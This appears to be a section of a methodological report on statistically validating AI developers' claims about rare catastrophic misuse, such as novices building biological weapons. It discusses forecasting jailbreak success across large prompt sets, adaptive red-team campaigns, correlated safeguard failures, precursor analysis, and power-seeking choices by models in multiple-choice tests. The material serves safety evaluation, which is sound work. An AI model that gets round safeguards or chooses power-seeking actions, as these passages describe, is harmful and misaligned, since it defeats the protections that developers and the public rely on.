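One way to study rare events with fewer trials is to look where they are most likely. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations concerns dangerous biology, and the validator grades 100,000 of those and 100,000 others. The grader finds 20 harmful answers in the risky group and none in the rest. The validator then weights each group's rate by its share of real traffic:

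overall rate = 0.001 × (20 / 100,000) + 0.999 × (0 / 100,000) = 2 per 10 million

The validator would have had to grade about 100 million randomly drawn conversations to find 20 such cases. The general method for avoiding this is importance sampling, which weights each case by how common its kind of conversation is in real use, divided by how common it is in the sample.

The estimate is precise only if the validator has put the dangerous conversations in the right group. For the other conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per 100,000, which is 150 times the estimated overall rate. A single harmful answer among them would have raised the estimate about 50-fold. The validator needs an independent reason to believe that harmful answers are very rare outside the risky group, such as an understanding of what causes them. Each group's share of conversations must also be accurate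 and up to date, because what people ask can change.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test that records no severe outcomes can provide more information than the zero count alone. A model may refuse a prompt on the first attempt but answer it once in 1,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of getting an answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test, then use the highest values to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts.

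The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n prompts exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues expect

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−k)

where A and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q(n) by three-quarters. In base 10, it falls from 4 to 3, then to 2.25 and about 1.69.

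| Number of prompts | Success rate of the best prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures. According to the forecast, someone with 100,000 prompts could find one that causes a failure about once in 50 attempts.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the model's chance of producing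 one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

Across all settings, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. But the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts had an average error of about 250-fold. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Reducing underestimates is important because a developer that relies on one may release a dangerous model.

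The results were better in a smaller experiment closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. In another experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability, across thousands of versions, that the model would choose a power-seeking or similar action in a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were accurate too, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

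The study supports extrapolation over two or three orders of magnitude when the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries, but extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to 1 billion would span six orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli's warning about software applies here. A formula that works in the range researchers can check may fail beyond it, and a long test with no failures would not reveal the error. The models also date from 2024, so a validator should repeat the check on the model being evaluated before relying on the forecast.

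### Where sampling stops being enough

All these methods assume that future prompts come from a stable source, but an attacker searches for prompts that work and improves them. A weakness that affects one in a billion ordinary prompts might take years to appear by chance, but an attacker could find it in an afternoon and publish it. The failure rate would then depend on how many people copied the prompt. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

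A validator can account for attackers' search for a working method by treating each expert campaign as one trial. Thirty independent campaigns without a success would give an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds. Reducing the bound to 1% would take about 300 such campaigns. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

A prompt that gets past the safeguards on one copy of a model will often work on every copy with the same safeguards, whereas a worn part usually affects only one aircraft. A long period without harm could therefore end in thousands of failures on one day. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face influenced one another, so a statistician could not treat their decisions as 700 independent trials.

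Separate safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a model's refusals and a filter each let through 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. If they failed independently, both would fail on 1 in a million. But suppose all the failures come from the hardest 1% of requests, on which each safeguard fails 10% of the time. Even if they fail independently within that 1%, both fail on 1 in 10,000 of all harmful requests, which is 100 times as often.

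Butler and Finelli describe a software experiment that showed this problem. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can easily miss such joint failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably never see it happen. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards should therefore test them together on the hardest requests it can find.

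Even one catastrophe may be too many, and no upper bound above zero rules one out. Deciding what chance is acceptable is not a statistical question. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that if engineers could not demonstrate the required reliability, society could openly accept a less demanding requirement or choose not to use the system. In 2011 they called this a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They had criticised an aviation standard for requiring a very low failure rate but accepting good development practices in place of proof. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it concluded that a catastrophe was sufficiently unlikely because it had followed its own testing policy.

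### What this means for claim C

To apply this to claim C, about novices and biological weapons, suppose Model X handles 1 billion conversations and no attack follows. Applying the rule of three to all of them would give an upper bound of 3 attacks per billion conversations, but almost none of those users wanted a weapon. If 20 people had seriously tried to make one, there would have been 20 relevant trials, and the upper bound on their chance of success would be about 14%. But nobody knows how many people tried, and an attempt could succeed or fail months after the conversations ended.

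The absence of attacks is also weak evidence because attacks were rare before AI. Suppose the expected rate were 0.01 attacks a year without Model X and 0.05 if the model were dangerous. A year without an attack would have a probability of 99% in the first case and 95% in the second. It would raise the odds that the model is safe by only about 4%, and doubling them would take about 17 years without an attack. These rates are invented, but when attacks are this rare, even a fivefold increase would be very hard to detect in the record.

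The rates of harmful responses about biological weapons are contested and mostly unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that such responses are too rare for a test of feasible size to detect. A validator can still use the methods in this section to test narrower claims related to claim C. It could oversample conversations about dangerous biology to estimate how often Model X gives a prohibited answer, and forecast how successful the best of 100,000 prompts would be. It could also commission expert campaigns and, as a positive control, measure how often they succeed against a model that has the dangerous knowledge. Each result would show how easily someone could obtain the information, but not whether a novice could use it.

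If a developer suspects that the harm is too rare to test in this way, Kaur recommends that it state that clean results cannot certify safety and name the other evidence it relies on. The developer should therefore record the bounds on prohibited answers and successful campaigns as separate entries in the register of claims. For claim C itself, it should state that the absence of an attack provides almost no support, and give its evidence about the individual steps an attack would require.

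## Severe and rare outcomes: testing the steps that lead to them

A biological attack of the kind claim C covers would be the last of several steps, and a validator can test some of the earlier ones. The validator lists the steps in order, looks for evidence about each, and revises the estimate whenever someone completes any of them.

### The path for claim C

A novice who wants to make a biological weapon with help from a hypothetical Model X would need an account that allows detailed questions about biology, a way past the safeguards, better advice than an internet search would give, and the practical skill to follow it. The table uses invented percentages to show the share of people who pass each step among those who reach it.

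| Step | Share who pass | Where the evidence comes from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 30% | Test applications by the validator, and records of refused and banned accounts | People who borrow or steal an account |
| Failure of safeguards | 10% | Expert campaigns, with a positive control | Attackers with more time or newer methods |
| Useful advice | 20% | Specialists' grades for answers given with safeguards off | Advice that reads well but fails in practice |
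| Practical skill | 5% | Laboratory trials of novices on harmless proxy tasks | People more determined than volunteers |

chance of success per attempt = 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0003

The estimate is 3 in 10,000. If later expert campaigns got past the safeguards 30% of the time, it would rise to 9 in 10,000. If the validator found a real user who had already received useful advice, only the last step would remain, and that person's chance of success would be 5%, about 170 times the original estimate. Receiving that advice is a precursor, an event that completes part of the path to a severe outcome without reaching it.

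The percentage for each step must apply to the people who reached that step, because they may differ from novices in general. Someone persistent enough to get past the safeguards may also be persistent in a laboratory. If 5% of all novices have the practical skill but 20% of those who got that far do, a developer who used the 5% figure would understate the risk fourfold. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate each step of a cyberattack on the assumption that the attacker had completed the one before. However, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most current models assume independent inputs, usually without justification.

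*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that trials of practical skill test people with the AI, people without it, and the AI alone. It measures uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, a ratio that was 0.8 in the wet-lab trial. It also recommends making trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift of concern, such as fivefold. A fivefold threshold seems too lax for claim C, since even a threefold rise in practical skill would triple the whole estimate.

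Their test for a proxy task is also fairly weak. They suggest that scores on the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in scores on similar tasks, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a developer knows each of the four probabilities to within a factor of three. When the developer multiplies the probabilities, their errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

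3^√4 = 3² = 9

If all four err in the same direction, nothing cancels:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

If the errors were independent, the range for claim C would be from 1 in 30,000 attempts to 1 in 370. If they were all in the same direction, it would be from 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 41. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of about 32.

The errors probably share causes. Experts who supply all four figures will overestimate several steps if they overrate what AI can do for people, and may underestimate several if they base the figures on an old model. A validator should therefore ask what the estimates have in common before refining any of them. If the errors were independent, measuring one step exactly would reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of 9 to about 7. But if a single cause explained all four errors, measuring one step would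 also show how wrong the other estimates were.

More detail can make this problem worse. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Few developers could find evidence for 45 correlations, so a short path with ranges that reflect the real uncertainty is usually better than a long one.

The estimate also covers only one path, but an attacker might use several AI models or recruit someone who already has the skill. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they include only some scenarios. A developer can use a lower bound to show that a risk is too high, but not to show that it is acceptable.

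### How the nuclear industry uses precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied precursors since 1979. Through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, it looks for events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if other things had also failed. Analysts place the failures that occurred into existing models of how accidents unfold, then calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core (NRC, 1999). The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

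The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year. Plant operators filed 165 event reports, and the NRC screened out 141 of them. Nine of the other 24 events proved to be precursors, including a Texas reactor's loss of its outside power supply, which had a conditional probability of 4 in a million. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding on a failed generator, for which the operator had filed no event report. AI validators should likewise look for precursors themselves as well as collect developers' reports.

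The number of precursors is a poor measure of the total risk. The NRC identified 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the risk. Those two were, on average, about 67 times as serious as the others. Hunter takes the lack of any significant upward trend as a sign that the industry's risk management is effective. This is weak evidence, because a real change in risk could easily go unnoticed when two events account for most of the total.

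Validators can use the programme's records to compare how often generators fail or plants lose power with the rates the risk models assumed. The records can't confirm the conditional probabilities, because those come from the same models. Actual accidents are too rare to confirm them either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 262 precursors among 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. In that period the US had one severe core-damage accident at a commercial plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979. One accident is compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6.

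Unlike AI validators, the NRC also pools events from across its industry. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to assess all plants together, which gave analysts far more events than any single plant could provide. AI developers could pool their precursors too, but they would first have to agree on what to count.

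### What the Space Shuttle and the banks could check

In 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it as high as 1 in 100.

NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than 1 in a million. The engineers' figure fits the record well, but so would any rate from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The record is therefore enough to rule out a wildly optimistic estimate, but not to determine the exact risk.

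It could do this only after people had died. Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but there would be a 79% chance of such a record even if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight. The successful flights therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate. Evidence about the parts would have been more useful, and some already existed, because seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights.

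Bank supervisors gave up on one kind of model whose predictions were too extreme to check. Under rules agreed in 2004, banks could use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The capital had to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000, yet the rules required only five years of a bank's own data. The chance that five years would include one with losses above that level is about 0.5%. With a correct model of trading losses, losses exceed the model's estimate an average of 2.5 times a year. With a correct model of operational losses, that many would take an average of 2,500 years.

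In 2017, the Basel Committee replaced these models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses, objecting that the models were complex and their results hard to compare. Both problems were hard to fix because data was scarce. Banks could build very different models, and they could not realistically collect enough loss data to show which were wrong. They could still validate their estimates of small, frequent losses, but those estimates did not determine how much capital they needed.

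AI regulators could similarly require particular safeguards once a model passes a capability test, without asking the developer for a probability of catastrophe. This would be cruder than a good risk model, but a validator could check whether the developer had complied.

### Current estimates of AI-enabled harm

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate for biology. It considers an individual or very small group that starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate combines six quantities, including how many people could make the virus, how many would try, and how many deaths would follow.

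In the main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes the newly capable people are less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

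Two other studies asked groups of forecasters to estimate the overall risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Source | Event | Yearly chance now | Yearly chance with more capable AI |
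|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by one person or a very small group | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, median expert | Human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as successful in the laboratory |

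The central estimates describe different events, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. Parry and colleagues include laboratory accidents, for example, while Righetti includes only deliberate attacks by lone actors. The sources also overlap, since Righetti used data from a forecasting survey, and the reviewers commented on the finished analysis and worked with the same six quantities. Their agreement therefore can't show whether the model omits something important.

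The ranges are more informative. Righetti's range for capable AI runs from today's central estimate to almost 90 times that. A developer could use this to identify which assumptions matter, but would struggle to defend a release decision that depended on the difference between 0.5% and 2%.

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, one for each scenario. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker in a year, the chance of success, and the damage. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these quantities for one ransomware scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts.

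In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Close agreement about the steps of an attack can hide a large disagreement about how many people will try it. The number of people who will try is also the hardest part of claim C to test.

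In two scenarios, the modeled risk was lower with AI available in late 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to how Claude handled uncertainty. For example, an attack without AI might have a 95% chance of causing $1 million in damage and a 5% chance of causing $100 million, for an average of about $6 million. If an estimator predicts exactly $2 million in damage with AI, the average falls by two-thirds, even though the typical attack has become twice as damaging. A validator should compare the full ranges of possible damage before concluding that a risk has fallen.

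Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method, acknowledges that there is too little data on AI-related harm to validate such risk models properly. Using AI to supply the estimates adds another difficulty, because that AI may share the blind spots of the systems being assessed.

### Whether good forecasters can be trusted on catastrophe

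Validators can score forecasters on events that happen sooner. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 participants to predict the results of the wet-lab trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those with the internet alone would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 40% with AI, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, though only 17 of them took part.

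Sixty-five participants then reconsidered the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Such a small change may be reasonable despite the fivefold error, because the trial tested models from 2025 and an outbreak in 2028 might not involve AI. The forecasts also moved closer together, but this is only weak evidence that they became more accurate, because participants had seen one another's answers.

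Skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions on 172 questions, 38 of which have since been resolved. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with how high participants rated the long-term risks, so the results so far can't show whether the optimists or the pessimists are more credible. They also don't prove that accurate forecasters are bad at judging catastrophes, because nobody has been able to score those judgments.

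*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of debate in the same tournament barely changed either side's views.

Across the two studies, forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests and later overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. In an estimate for claim C, these opposite errors could partly cancel and produce a reasonable total by luck, so a validator should score forecasts of each step separately.

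The forecasts also need precise wording. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Whether they were right depends partly on whether the chlorine bombs insurgents used in Iraq in 2007 count as such an attack.

### Two readings of a near miss

When someone completes part of the path to a severe outcome and then fails, the developer can argue that its defences worked and a critic can argue that they nearly failed. Both may be right, but about different steps. Suppose the developer of Model X predicts that one person a year will get past the safeguards and receive useful advice, but the validator finds six, all of whom then fail in the laboratory.

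Six people have passed the early steps, six times as many as predicted. All six failed at the last step, but this would happen 74% of the time if 5% of such people could succeed, and 38% of the time if 15% could. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about practical skill, while the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.05 a year to about 0.3. If the developer had predicted six such people, the same record would have been mildly reassuring. How to interpret the record depends on what was predicted, which is a good reason to register predictions for precursors as well as for the final outcome.

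The validator also needs to know what stopped each person. A defence worked as intended if a monitor detected the attempt and staff closed the account, but the defences shouldn't be credited if the person lost interest or ran out of money. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, so its monitoring can't explain why the damage wasn't worse.

A failure that did not cause a disaster does not necessarily show a safety margin. On one Shuttle flight before Challenger, hot gas eroded a booster seal to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage was evidence that nobody understood how they behaved. A seal failed completely on Challenger, which launched on an unusually cold morning.

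A validator can test how narrowly harm was avoided by repeating the near miss with small changes. If a monitor stopped someone from misusing Model X, the validator could replay the conversation in 100 variations, with different wording, languages and accounts. If the monitor caught 95 of them, the developer could reasonably say that its defence had held. If it caught only 20, the original attempt probably failed because of how that person phrased the request, and the developer should raise its estimate of the probability that the safeguards fail.
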